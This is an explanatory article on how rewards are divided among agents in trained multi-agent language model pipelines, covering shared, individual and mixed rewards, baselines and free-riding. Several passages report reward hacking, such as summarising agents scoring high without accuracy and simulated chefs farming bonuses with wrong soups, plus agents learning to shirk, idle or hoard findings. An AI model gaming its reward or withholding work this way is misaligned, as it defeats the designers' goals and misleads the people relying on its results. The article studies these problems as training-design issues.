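# Team versus individual credit assignment in multi-agent language model pipelines

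## How teams of language model agents are built and trained

A multi-agent language model pipeline is a set of language model instances that work on the same task and produce one joint result. Each instance, called an agent, has its own role, its own context (the text it can read) and its own outputs, which feed other agents. When developers train a pipeline on how good its results are, they face the problem of credit assignment, which is deciding what reward each agent gets for a result that several agents produced. Economists study this problem in teams of workers, and researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning studied it in game-playing agents well before language model pipelines existed. The choice of reward affects how agents behave as well as how fast they learn, because a badly chosen reward can train an agent to leave the work to its teammates or to interfere with them.

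People build teams because a single model can hold only a limited amount of text in its context and does one thing at a time. But if half of a job has to happen in order, no number of agents will more than double the speed. Computer scientists have known about this limit for decades, and Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* that it applies to teams of language models. They tested teams of up to five agents on twenty coding subtasks, and the teams sped up most when the subtasks were independent and hardly at all when most of them depended on one another.

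### Sequence, orchestrator, debate

In a sequence, one agent's output is the next agent's input. For example, a Thinker might write out reasoning, which a Solver reads before giving the answer. *ReMA* (2025) also works this way, with a high-level agent that plans and monitors and a low-level agent that does the detailed work. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2026), a searcher collects documents until it judges them sufficient, and a generator answers from those documents.

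An orchestrator splits a task into parts and assigns them to workers, which need not know of each other. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the orchestrator system behind the Research feature of its model Claude, in which one agent plans the research and creates others that search in parallel.

In a debate, several agents work on the same question and criticise one another's arguments, and then a judge or a vote decides the answer.

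Many systems mix these approaches or fit none of them neatly. *s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) runs copies of one model with no leader, roles or turn order. Each copy has one tool for sending messages and another for reading them. If a leader is useful, the copies have to learn to establish one.

### From a score to an update

Reinforcement learning repeats four steps. First, the pipeline runs on a task from start to finish to produce one rollout. Second, a grader, which may be a unit test, a check against a known answer, or another model, scores the result. Third, the training software subtracts a baseline, roughly the expected score on that task, from the actual score to get the advantage. Fourth, the software slightly adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens (word pieces) in the rollout more likely if the advantage was positive and less likely if it was negative.

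For one agent, the direction of that nudge is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[(R-b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $J$ the expected score, $R$ the score of this rollout and $b$ the baseline. $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability the model gives to token $a_t$ after the text $h_t$. The sum points toward weights that make this rollout's tokens more likely. The sign of $R-b$ determines whether the update moves toward or away from those weights, and its size determines how far. Subtracting $b$ makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average, as long as $b$ does not depend on the tokens.

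Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for language models, gets its baseline by running the same task several times. It takes the average score of the group as the baseline and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

Suppose a Thinker and a Solver attempt the question "How many minutes are there in 3.5 hours?" four times. Each attempt scores 1 if the answer is 210 and 0 otherwise. All the numbers here are invented.

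| Rollout | Thinker's reasoning | Solver's answer | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong: 3 hours 50 minutes | 210, worked out afresh | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Right: 3.5 × 60 | 201, a slip | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Wrong: 3 hours 50 minutes | 230, following the Thinker | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Wrong: 3 hours 50 minutes | 230, following the Thinker | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the one successful rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each failed rollout gets −0.58. If all four rollouts had scored the same, every advantage would have been zero and the agents would have learned nothing from the task.

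In a team, the update has one such term for each agent $i$:

$$(R_i - b_i)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})$$

A credit rule converts the outcome of a rollout into the numbers $R_i$. Jha and colleagues use one of the simplest. They run eight independent teams on each problem, compare the eight team rewards as GRPO would compare the rewards of eight single answers, and assign each team's advantage to every token its members generate.

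### Who earned the score?

Look again at rollout 1. The Thinker made a mistake, the Solver recovered, and the answer was right. Whom should training reinforce?

If both agents get the team's advantage, the update makes the Thinker's mistake more likely. In rollout 2, it makes the only correct reasoning in the group less likely. Neither case is unusual. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained several pipelines in which every role received the score of the final answer. On maths problems, they found that wrong and unfinished outputs earned reward because another agent still got the final answer right. Park and colleagues describe how agents can also lose reward because of another agent's mistakes. A searcher can find everything the generator needs and still lose reward when the generator gets the answer wrong, while a generator can lose reward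 on a question that bad search made unanswerable.

Sharing the score can still work despite a few misdirected updates. If sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does, it receives a higher average advantage over thousands of rollouts, and the Thinker improves. Jha and colleagues rely on this. Training reinforces behaviour that distinguishes successful teams from failed ones, while the updates for behaviour common to both cancel out. The drawback is noise, because each agent's signal also reflects the other agents' luck and mistakes, which make up most of the signal in a large team.

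A new credit rule can reduce noise in training while still training the agent to raise the team score, or it can change what the agent is trained to do. For example, if the Thinker is rewarded for reasoning that a grader likes, it learns to write that kind of reasoning whether or not the Solver can use it. Papers on credit assignment often describe both kinds of change as "better credit".

Four rules come up again and again. Write $G$ for the team objective, meaning the quantity the designer wants the whole pipeline to maximise.

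- A shared reward gives every agent the full team score, the designer's measure of $G$.
- An individual reward scores each agent on its own output or role, so the Thinker would lose marks for its reasoning in rollout 1.
- A difference reward is the team score minus the score the team would have had without the agent's contribution, or with some default in its place; if the Solver would have reached 210 with no reasoning to read, the Thinker earns nothing.
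- A Shapley share, which comes from cooperative game theory, averages an agent's marginal contribution over all the orders in which the team could have assembled.

### Trained rewards, prompted payoffs and instructions

People who write about agents use "reward" loosely, which causes confusion. A trained reward is the number $R_i$ in the update that changes the agent's weights, and the agent need not read anything about it. A prompted payoff is a sentence in the agent's context, such as "you earn ten points for every ticket you close", and it doesn't change the weights. An instruction, such as "ask the lead if your task is unclear", is also in the context but includes no payoff.

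Most studies of how agents behave in groups take a finished model and vary the payoff or the instruction, while most work on credit methods varies the reward used in training. Jha and colleagues, for instance, trained some teams on the team's success and others on each agent's own success, with messaging switched on in both. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) put existing models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, without further training, into simulated everyday tasks where each agent served a different user. They found that naming a team leader and clearly stating priorities helped when the agents shared a budget. They also changed the software around the agents to block an agent from placing a group order until it had read its messages, which rescued more failed orders than running them again.

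Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) varied both training and prompting in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*. They trained a pair of agents by the ReMA method, then added a prompt instruction against trivial replies. Training lowered accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 75.0 to 74.4 per cent, and the added instruction raised it to 75.6.

Results about incentives described in a prompt do not always carry over to incentives applied through training, or the reverse. If a model grabs a shared budget because its prompt offers points for doing so, that is evidence of how the model, given its existing training, responds to a described incentive, but not of how it would behave after several hundred updates on that payoff. Conversely, an agent's prompt can include "help your teammates" throughout training while every update favours whatever raised the agent's own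 score.

### When agents share weights

Agents with different roles are often the same model. In ReMA, described by Zhang and colleagues, the planner and reasoner share one set of weights and differ only in the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell each its role. Other designs give each role its own model. *UnityMAS-O* (2026), a framework for training such pipelines, supports both designs and also lets related roles share a model while the rest use separate ones. Separate models can specialise further, but they need more memory and computation.

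With separate weights, each role's term in the update changes only that role's model. With shared weights, the terms are added together and update one model, so credit assigned to one role also changes behaviour in the other. When rollout 2 discourages "3.5 × 60" in the Thinker, it also discourages that step in the Solver, at least to the extent that the model behaves the same way under both prompts. The benefit of sharing weights is that one model learns from every role's experience, so a skill learned in one role can carry over to another.

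Sharing weights does not give the agents a common goal. The agents in the experiments of Jha and colleagues were identical copies, but rewarding each for its own success still created a social dilemma that undermined cooperation. The agents' goals depend on the number that multiplies each agent's tokens in the training update. If keeping a finding to itself raised one copy's reward, the update makes all the copies more likely to keep findings to themselves.

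Zeng and colleagues compared the two designs by training three kinds of pipeline on maths and code, at three model sizes, once with a single adapter for all roles and once with an adapter for each role. An adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model. Separate adapters learned faster in nearly every matched pair. In a voting pipeline, where three agents answer independently and an aggregator decides the final answer, models of 1.7 billion parameters peaked at 50.9 per cent on maths with separate adapters and 46.5 per cent with a shared one.

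The shared adapter learned more slowly because the training software averaged each output's loss over that output's own tokens, which gave a token in a short output more weight than a token in a long one. The aggregator's outputs were much shorter than the voters', so the aggregator contributed well over its share of the common gradient and the voters learned slowly. When Zeng and colleagues scaled each role's loss by its average output length, the shared adapter in that pipeline learned almost as fast as the separate ones and its peak accuracy was within noise of theirs, though accuracy later declined for both. Each configuration in the main comparison was trained only once, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The reweighting result is more persuasive because correcting for the suspected cause closed the gap. It also means that output length is an implicit part of credit assignment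 in a pipeline with shared weights, since it affects which role the model learns most from even when every role receives the same reward.

### Team training in late 2026

Companies now run much larger teams than academic researchers train. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) reported that sixteen agents had written a compiler that could compile the Linux kernel. By November the number was a thousand. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes one lead and 999 helpers that reproduced a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, sharing notes and claiming tasks through a common database. The prompt set the hierarchy in that run by instructing the lead to split the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers to expect work from the lead. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* documents a preview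 feature of its Antigravity coding tool in which named agents divide a task, coordinate on a message board and have a verifier check their work.

Companies have mostly not disclosed whether they train their models to work in teams. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) reviewed the material available up to May 2026 and found that OpenAI and Anthropic had described how teams of their coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, run, but had not disclosed whether coordination was a training target. The clearest public exception was Kimi K2.5, which its developer, Moonshot, trained to direct sub-agents. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team describes true multi-agent systems as "still in their infancy". It observes that agents cooperate well when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must treat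 one another as long-lived peers with their own goals.

Open research has used small models and small teams, with mixed results. Jha and colleagues trained teams of four on models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. On problems that required pooling private information, teams with twice as many agents as in training solved over 25 times as many as the strongest baseline. In a search task, the teams beat independent attempts by up to 9.4 percentage points. Zeng and colleagues ran a control that few studies include, and their results were less favorable to joint training. They trained one model alone, put it in every role of an untrained pipeline, and found that it matched or beat the jointly trained voting and orchestrator pipelines. Joint training did better only in a pipeline where an evaluator sends answers back for revision, and only with separate adapters.

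Cost is no longer much of an obstacle at this scale. The worked example in Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (late November 2026) takes about five hours on two data-centre chips and costs roughly $50. Methods for dividing credit among agents are scarce. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) lists 56 core credit assignment methods for language models, collected up to the end of July 2026, of which four were for multi-agent systems.

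## Shared rewards and individual rewards

A shared reward sets $R_i = G$ for every agent $i$, while an individual reward sets $R_i = g_i$, the agent's score for its own output or role. A designer can also mix the two, with a weight $a$ between 0 and 1:

$$R_i = a\,g_i + (1-a)\,G$$

If the Thinker's reasoning scores 0 but the Solver's answer earns the team 1, an even mixture pays the Thinker 0.5.

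In a survey of orchestration traces covering 84 works, Zhang classed the rewards in 10 as shared, 4 as individual and 15 as hybrid. Many of the rest are benchmarks or background works with no reward design, and Zhang picked the works by hand, so the counts give only a rough idea of how common each type is.

### Why share the score?

Under a shared reward, each agent's reward is the team's reward, so an agent cannot raise its own expected reward by lowering the team's. Each agent's update follows the gradient of expected $G$ with respect to that agent's weights, so all the agents are trained to increase the same quantity. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning call this setting a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which several agents, each observing only part of the situation, act to maximise one common reward.

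A shared reward also needs only one grader. A designer who can run a program against its tests doesn't have to decide what makes a good plan or a good code review. In *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that individual rewards require careful manual design, and they use a small game to show how a reasonable-looking design goes wrong. Two agents each choose action A or B, and the designer splits the team's total reward between them in one of two ways.

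| Agent 1, agent 2 | Team total | First split | Second split |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 10 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| A, B | 7 | 3, 4 | 1, 6 |
| B, A | 7 | 4, 3 | 6, 1 |
| B, B | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

When both agents choose A, an agent that switches to B loses three points under a shared reward. Under the first split it loses one, so A, A is still stable. Under the second split it gains one point while the team loses three. The agents then settle on A, B or B, A, for a total of 7, or they choose at random with even odds, for an average of 6. The shares add up to the team total in every row of both splits, so this property alone is not enough to protect the team objective.

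A shared reward doesn't guarantee the best outcome either. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and the team receives 10 points if both choose A, 7 if both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ. Once both have learned to choose B, the team's reward falls from 7 to 0 if only one switches, so training can leave them there. But they are stuck because they failed to coordinate, and neither would gain from making the team do worse.

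### MAGRPO

Liu and colleagues' training method, MAGRPO (multi-agent group relative policy optimisation), uses a shared reward. Like the method of Jha and colleagues, it compares several joint attempts at the same task and gives all the agents in an attempt the same advantage. It subtracts the group's average but, unlike ordinary GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation. If an attempt has several turns, the score at each turn is the sum of the rewards from that turn onward. The idea is older than language models. The current version of *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies the update as the decentralised policy gradient of Peshkin and colleagues, with a baseline computed from a group of samples.

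In the coding experiment, two 3-billion-parameter models wrote one Python program together. One wrote a helper function and the other the main function, without seeing the helper's code. The team score rewarded complete functions, valid syntax, passed tests and use of the helper, in that order, and an attempt that failed one of these checks earned nothing for the next. On a set of problems that divide naturally into parts, the pair passed 40.1 per cent of tests before training and 71.2 per cent after. Given a second turn with feedback on errors, the trained pair passed 75.0 per cent. A single 7-billion-parameter model passed 63.4 per cent before training and 66.7 per cent after.

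A shared reward can teach two agents to fit their work together without talking to each other. Liu and colleagues did not train a pair on individual rewards for comparison, so their experiment does not show that shared rewards work better. The score also included a bonus for calling the helper, which directly rewarded one form of cooperation. Even so, the main agent often wrote a backup solution in case the helper's function failed. The backup protects the team score, but it makes the reward both agents receive depend less on the helper's work.

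The writing experiment shows that a single shared reward can still be a poor measure of quality. Two agents summarised Reddit posts, one briefly and one at length. After training, they achieved 94.5 per cent of the maximum score, compared with 23.2 per cent for an untrained pair. But the score measured only the relative length and vocabulary of the two summaries, how many words they had in common, and their use of transition words, not whether they were accurate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such simple rewards are prone to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what the designer wanted.

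### How much noise do teammates add?

The noise in a shared reward grows with the size of the team. Suppose $G$ is the sum of $K$ independent contributions, each 0 or 1 with probability one half. An agent that turns its own 0 into a 1 raises $G$ by 1. Each of the other agents adds a variance of 1/4, so their combined contribution has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sqrt{K-1}}{2}$$

For two agents that is 0.5, or half the effect that training needs to detect. For 101 agents it is 5, or five times the effect.

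In the larger team, the baseline is the expected score of 50.5. If one agent succeeds but no more than 49 of the other 100 do, the team scores below the baseline and the update discourages what that agent did. This happens in about 46 per cent of the agent's successes. By symmetry, the update encourages about 46 per cent of its failures. Training still moves in the right direction on average, but only because about 54 per cent of updates push the agent the right way.

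More rollouts solve the problem, but the number needed grows with the number of agents, $K$. One could estimate the agent's effect by comparing the average score when it succeeds with the average score when it fails. It takes about $4(K-1)$ rollouts for the true difference to be twice the standard error of that estimate, which is 4 rollouts for two agents and 400 for 101.

Real pipelines are rarely sums of independent parts, and some make credit assignment harder than a sum would. In a chain where every step has to succeed, an agent's success makes a difference only if all the other agents succeed too. If ten agents each succeed half the time, independently of one another, the other nine all succeed in an average of one rollout in 512.

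Researchers disagree about whether to reduce this noise with a critic, a second learned model that predicts the score from the situation so far. Training can then subtract the predicted score from the actual one. *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* argues for critics, on the grounds that methods that score whole rollouts have high variance and need more samples. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) favours group averages because a critic that sees the whole team takes a lot of computation and is unstable at the scale of language models.

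### Scoring each agent on its own work

An individual reward does not depend on the other agents' luck. In the team of 101, if $g_i$ is the agent's own contribution, a success always scores 1 and a failure always scores 0. The agent can also be scored as soon as it finishes, while a shared reward can't be computed until the whole pipeline finishes.

*MarsRL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses individual rewards in a pipeline with a Solver, a Verifier and a Corrector. The Solver answers a maths problem, the Verifier looks for errors, and the Corrector revises the answer if the Verifier reports any. If the Solver is right, the Verifier wrongly reports an error, and the Corrector still gives the right answer, a shared reward would credit the Verifier for an incorrect report.

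MarsRL therefore rewards the Solver and the Corrector when their own answers match the reference answer, and the Verifier when its verdict is right. Because no reward depends on later steps, the software can train on each output as soon as the agent completes it. This matters for long reasoning because a rollout with five steps of up to 64,000 tokens each can reach 320,000 tokens.

The starting model was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba. Before training, adding the Verifier and Corrector to the Solver slightly lowered the score on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, from 86.5 to 85.6 per cent. After training, the full pipeline scored 93.3 per cent. On the harder BeyondAIME set, its score rose from 63.3 to 73.8 per cent.

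When the developers trained only on the Solver's outputs, the pipeline scored 90.8 per cent on AIME and 66.0 on BeyondAIME. When they trained only on the outputs of the checking roles, the Verifier and Corrector, it scored 91.7 and 71.1. The second version also had the better Solver, though it had never trained on Solver outputs. This is probably because one model played every role and reasoned at greater length after learning to check. These results are good evidence for training the checking roles, but little evidence on whether individual rewards work better than shared ones, because the developers did not train the same pipeline on the final answer alone.

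The Verifier's reward also shows how hard it is to design a good local score. If the Solver is right nine times out of ten, a Verifier that approves everything earns 90 per cent of the available reward and contributes nothing. MarsRL found that the Verifier detected errors best when it was deliberately given more wrong solutions. A reward for the verdict also doesn't measure whether the error report is useful. A Verifier can correctly reject a solution but blame the wrong line, and it still receives full reward even though its report misdirects the Corrector.

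### When a local score rises and the team's falls

Suppose a worker earns one point for each coding subtask it passes and can use up to 60,000 tokens. Easy subtasks take 10,000 tokens each, and the worker passes them 95 per cent of the time. One hard subtask, the database module, takes 40,000 tokens, and the worker passes it half the time. Other workers could do the easy subtasks, but none of them will attempt the database module, which the program needs to run.

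| Worker's choice | Expected own score $g_i$ | Chance that the program runs, $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| Six easy subtasks | 5.7 | 0 |
| Two easy subtasks and the hard one | 2.4 | 0.5 |

When the worker takes the easy subtasks, its individual reward more than doubles, but the team's chance of success drops from one half to zero. Training makes the higher-scoring choice more likely, whether or not the worker intends harm or even knows about the database.

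The worker can also do its subtask in a way that others cannot use. Suppose its function returns a list of names, but the next agent's code expects names paired with email addresses. Each agent passes its own tests, but the combined program crashes. If agents also compete for points, they have a reason to obstruct their teammates.

In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) found that a local score diverged from the team's score in experiments with small neural networks rather than language models. They trained pairs of chefs in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen where the team earns 20 points for delivering a soup made of three onions. Because deliveries are rare early in training, the simulator also gives small bonuses, including 5 points for picking up a cooked soup, even one made to the wrong recipe. In 150 test episodes, chefs trained with these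 bonuses delivered 407 soups, none of which earned any points. Of these, 386 contained only one onion.

Results from the same kitchen show that who receives a bonus can matter as much as the bonus itself. A counter separated the two chefs, so one had to pass ingredients across for the other to cook. The team's average return was 0.4 when each bonus went only to the chef that performed the action, and 65.6 when the chefs split the same bonuses equally. Results varied widely over the five training runs, but the return fell in every run when the acting chef kept the whole bonus. In a second comparison, with an improved set of bonuses, the other chef stopped supplying ingredients when the cook got all the credit for putting them in the pot, and useful placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode.

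This result only partly supports the shared reward as defined above. Both versions split the delivery points equally between the chefs, and when Urgun and Gungor trained them on those points alone, the return was zero. The team learned to cooperate when it had frequent intermediate rewards and each one went to both chefs.

### How much of each?

A mixture tries to keep the clear signal of $g_i$ while making an agent pay for harm to the team. In the second split of the game with actions A and B, an agent that leaves A, A gains one point of its own and costs the team three. Under the mixture, its reward changes by

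$$a \cdot 1 - (1-a)\cdot 3 = 4a - 3$$

Leaving therefore pays only if $a$ is above 0.75, so even a modest share of the team score protects cooperation.

The worker with the database module needs a much larger share of the team reward. With the scores in the table, the hard subtask gives the higher reward only if $a$ is below about 0.13. This threshold is low partly because the worker's own score runs up to 6 and the team's only up to 1. Dividing the worker's score by 6 raises the threshold to about 0.48 without changing the task. A weight such as "half individual, half team" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much each score varies.

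Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, trained teams on the sum of the team score and the local score. This is twice the mixture with $a = 0.5$, and they did not tune the weighting. In their coding team, one agent wrote a program and another wrote tests for it. The team score was the share of trusted tests that the program passed. The coder's local score was the same share, computed on its own code, and the tester's was the share of its tests that a known correct program passed.

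The tester's score penalises tests that reject good code but gives full marks to a test that accepts any program, so only the team score rewards tests that catch mistakes. Zhao and colleagues weighted the two scores equally and did not try other weights, so it is unclear whether equal weighting was enough. Their trained teams reached 96.0 to 99.5 per cent accuracy on long planning tasks, compared with 14.0 to 47.0 per cent for a single trained agent. Those figures reflect the whole system, including the division into roles and a new sampling method, so they do not show which weight a designer should choose.

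### One baseline for agents with different jobs

The training software also has to choose which responses to compare. GRPO compares the rewards of several responses to the same prompt. In a team, by the second turn, a tester reads what the coder wrote in the first, so eight rollouts can give the tester eight different prompts. Zhao and colleagues therefore have each agent write four candidates from the same prompt at every turn. The software compares the four and continues the rollout from the best one. MarsRL also compares only responses to the same input.

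*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps complete rollouts and the shared reward, and changes only the baseline. It addresses a problem that arises because not every agent takes part in every rollout. In an invented example, a system attempts one question eight times. In four attempts, a verifier decides that it has enough evidence without calling the search agent, and all four answers are right. In the other four, it calls the search agent, and only one answer is right. The average score is 0.625 over all eight attempts, but 0.25 over the four that used the search agent.

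| Search agent's rollouts | Score | Advantage with the team's baseline | Advantage with its own baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The success | 1 | +0.77 | +1.73 |
| Each of the three failures | 0 | −1.29 | −0.58 |
| Average of the four | 0.25 | −0.77 | 0 |

With the team's baseline, training pushes down the probabilities of the search agent's outputs as a group, mostly because the verifier called the agent on harder attempts. This extra push cancels out over many batches, since a baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's own tokens leaves the average update unchanged, but it makes the updates in any one batch larger and more erratic.

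Feng and colleagues worked out how much larger. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the score over all rollouts, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ the same figures over the steps where agent $k$ is active. Leaving aside a correction that they found to be small, the team's baseline multiplies the average squared size of agent $k$'s update by

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

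For the search agent above, the factor is 1.4. It grows when an agent's scores are far from the team's average or vary much more than the team's do. Dr. MAS removes it by normalising each agent's advantage with that agent's own figures:

$$A_k = \frac{R-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Because the reward $R$ is still the team score, Dr. MAS reduces noise without changing what the agents are trained to maximize, and a Verifier can still get credit for a false alarm.

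Feng and colleagues trained a solver and a verifier on maths at two model sizes, 4 and 8 billion parameters, each with shared and with separate weights. They report a relative gain of 5.6 per cent in avg@16, the accuracy averaged over sixteen attempts per problem. The four configurations improved by between 2.2 and 4.5 percentage points, or 3.2 on average.

Their search results look stronger, with a relative gain of 15.2 per cent, but most of that comes from one configuration. With separate 7-billion-parameter models and one baseline for the whole team, the pipeline learned to stop calling its search agent and scored 28.0 per cent, compared with 43.8 per cent when each agent had its own baseline. The gain in the other three configurations was between about 1 and 2.4 percentage points.

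In the configuration that collapsed, Feng and colleagues also tested the two parts of the remedy separately. Giving each agent its own mean raised accuracy from 28.0 to 39.1 per cent, and giving each its own standard deviation instead raised it to 42.9 per cent. At least in this pipeline, correcting for the spread of the scores helped more than correcting for their average, and either correction alone prevented most of the damage.

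## Free-riding and lazy agents

Under a shared reward, an agent receives the full team score even when it added nothing to the result. People call this free-riding, but they use the term for three different problems. A worker may hold back because it bears the effort while others get most of the benefit. Training may leave an agent idle even though it gains nothing by being idle. Already trained models may also work less carefully in a group than they would alone. A new credit rule can remove a reason to hold back, but it can help only if the team is still being trained.

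### Why partners shirk

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, considered a team that divides its output among its members. Each member decides how hard to work and bears the burden of that work alone. The members can see the team's total output but not one another's effort, so their pay can depend only on the total. Holmstrom proved that no way of dividing the output leads everyone to work as hard as would be best for the team.

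Take four agents, and suppose that each one that works adds 0.2 to the output at a cost to itself of 0.1.

| What the agent receives | Gain from working | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of what it adds | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| All of what it adds | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 |

The work is worth doing because it produces twice the value of the effort it takes. But an agent that gets a quarter of the gain loses 0.05 by working, so it shirks. If all four shirk, each ends up with nothing, whereas each would have gained 0.1 if all had worked. An unequal division doesn't solve the problem, because an agent benefits from working only if it gets more than half of what it adds, and only one agent can get more than half.

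For the general case, let $x$ be the team's output, $a_i$ member $i$'s effort, $v_i(a_i)$ the cost of that effort and $s_i(x)$ the member's pay. Effort is at its best level for the team when a little more of it would add exactly as much output as it costs:

$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i} = v_i'(a_i)$$

A member who considers only its own pay stops where

$$s_i'(x)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i} = v_i'(a_i)$$

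The two conditions agree only if $s_i'(x) = 1$, meaning every member receives the whole of any extra output. With $n$ members, total pay would rise by $n$ for each extra unit produced, but the team has only that unit to share.

This short argument assumes that pay changes smoothly with output. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a proof that also covers rules under which pay jumps. If output falls slightly, nobody knows who shirked, so the rule has to cut every member's pay by enough to deter shirking. Those cuts add up to about $n$ times the lost output, but a team that pays out exactly what it produces can cut total pay only by the lost output itself.

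A simple bonus works if the team's pay does not have to equal exactly what it produces. In Border's example, each member receives a fixed sum, larger than its cost of effort, if output reaches the best level, and nothing if output falls short. A single shirker therefore loses its whole bonus. Someone outside the team has to keep the output when the team misses the target, and Holmstrom saw this as an advantage of firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) added that such a contract does not always produce the best effort when the members dislike risk.

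### When tokens have a price

Training rewards, unlike money divided among a team, don't have to add up to the team's output. A shared reward gives each of four agents the full $G$, so each agent receives everything it adds, which satisfies the condition $s_i'(x) = 1$. The motive for shirking that Holmstrom identified is therefore absent.

Giving each agent a quarter of $G$ would not create a motive to shirk either. If effort carries no penalty, a gain of 0.05 is enough to favor it. GRPO would also undo the division, because it divides each reward by the group's standard deviation, which would shrink to a quarter too. An agent has a motive to shirk only if it receives part of the reward and is itself penalized for effort, and training does not penalize an agent's tokens unless the designer adds a penalty.

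Designers sometimes do, because long outputs are slow and expensive. A common form is

$$R_i = G - \lambda \ell_i$$

where $\ell_i$ is the number of tokens that agent $i$ writes and $\lambda$ is the price of a token. Suppose the work in the example above takes enough tokens to cost 0.1. An agent that receives the full $G$ still does it, and stops only if the charge exceeds 0.2. But if the designer first divides $G$ among the four agents and then subtracts each agent's own charge, the agent gains 0.05 and pays 0.1. That is Holmstrom's problem again, and GRPO's scaling can't remove it because it shrinks or enlarges both terms together.

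Charging each agent only for its own tokens can also distort behaviour when every agent receives the full $G$. Suppose a researcher agent saves 500 tokens by leaving out its sources, and the writer agent then spends 3,000 tokens finding them again. The final report is the same, the researcher's reward is higher, and the team has used 2,500 more tokens. Charging every agent for the whole team's tokens removes the incentive to shift token use onto teammates, but each agent's reward then also varies with how much its teammates write.

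*Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (Yu and Pant, 2026) applies the economics of teams to software agents and argues that they share the benefit of success while each bears the cost of its own computing. This describes agents whose reward includes their own computing bill. When an agent is trained on $G$ alone, the company running it pays that bill, so the agent has no equivalent of a worker's fatigue.

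### Agents that learn to stay out of the way

An agent can become idle in training even when there is no penalty for effort. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag et al., 2017) called this the "lazy agent" problem. It describes experiments that trained pairs of agents, controlled by small neural networks, on tasks in simple grid worlds for a single team reward. When one central network chose both agents' actions, it sometimes learned to use one agent and leave the other inactive. The second agent's early attempts got in the first one's way and lowered the team's reward, so training discouraged the second agent from acting. The paper compares this to a soccer team trained on the number of goals it scores, where the weaker player learns to stop shooting because their shots go in less often.

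The same thing can happen to a Thinker and a Solver. Suppose the Solver gets 70 per cent of questions right alone, 60 per cent with an untrained Thinker's plans, and 85 per cent with a well-trained Thinker's plans. Early in training, an empty plan raises the team's score by 10 points, so the updates make empty plans more likely. The Thinker then writes fewer real plans, so it has fewer chances to produce a good one. The team can settle at 70 per cent even though every update pointed toward a higher score.

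*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that some Solvers score higher on MATH500 alone than with a Thinker. The paper's method gives a redundant agent zero credit, which is still better than the negative credit for a harmful plan, so the Thinker in this example would still learn to write nothing.

Idleness spreads when rollouts with empty plans score above average, or when the training software gives them extra weight. Unearned credit alone isn't enough, because an idle Thinker gains credit when the Solver succeeds without it but loses credit when the Solver fails. Idleness can also spread under individual rewards if an agent gets no credit for helping. In Urgun and Gungor's kitchen, one chef stopped supplying ingredients once the other got all the credit for using them.

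Sunehag and colleagues' remedy was to learn a separate value for each agent from the team reward. A value here is an estimate, $Q$, of the future reward to expect after an action. They assumed that the team's value is roughly a sum of one part per agent:

$$Q(h,a) \approx \sum_i \tilde Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

Each part depends only on what agent $i$ has observed, $h_i$, and on its own action, $a_i$. Training adjusts the parts until their sum predicts the team reward, and each agent then picks the action with the highest value in its own part. Across seven versions of the tasks, with ten runs each, this method worked much better than a central network or agents that learned separately from the team reward.

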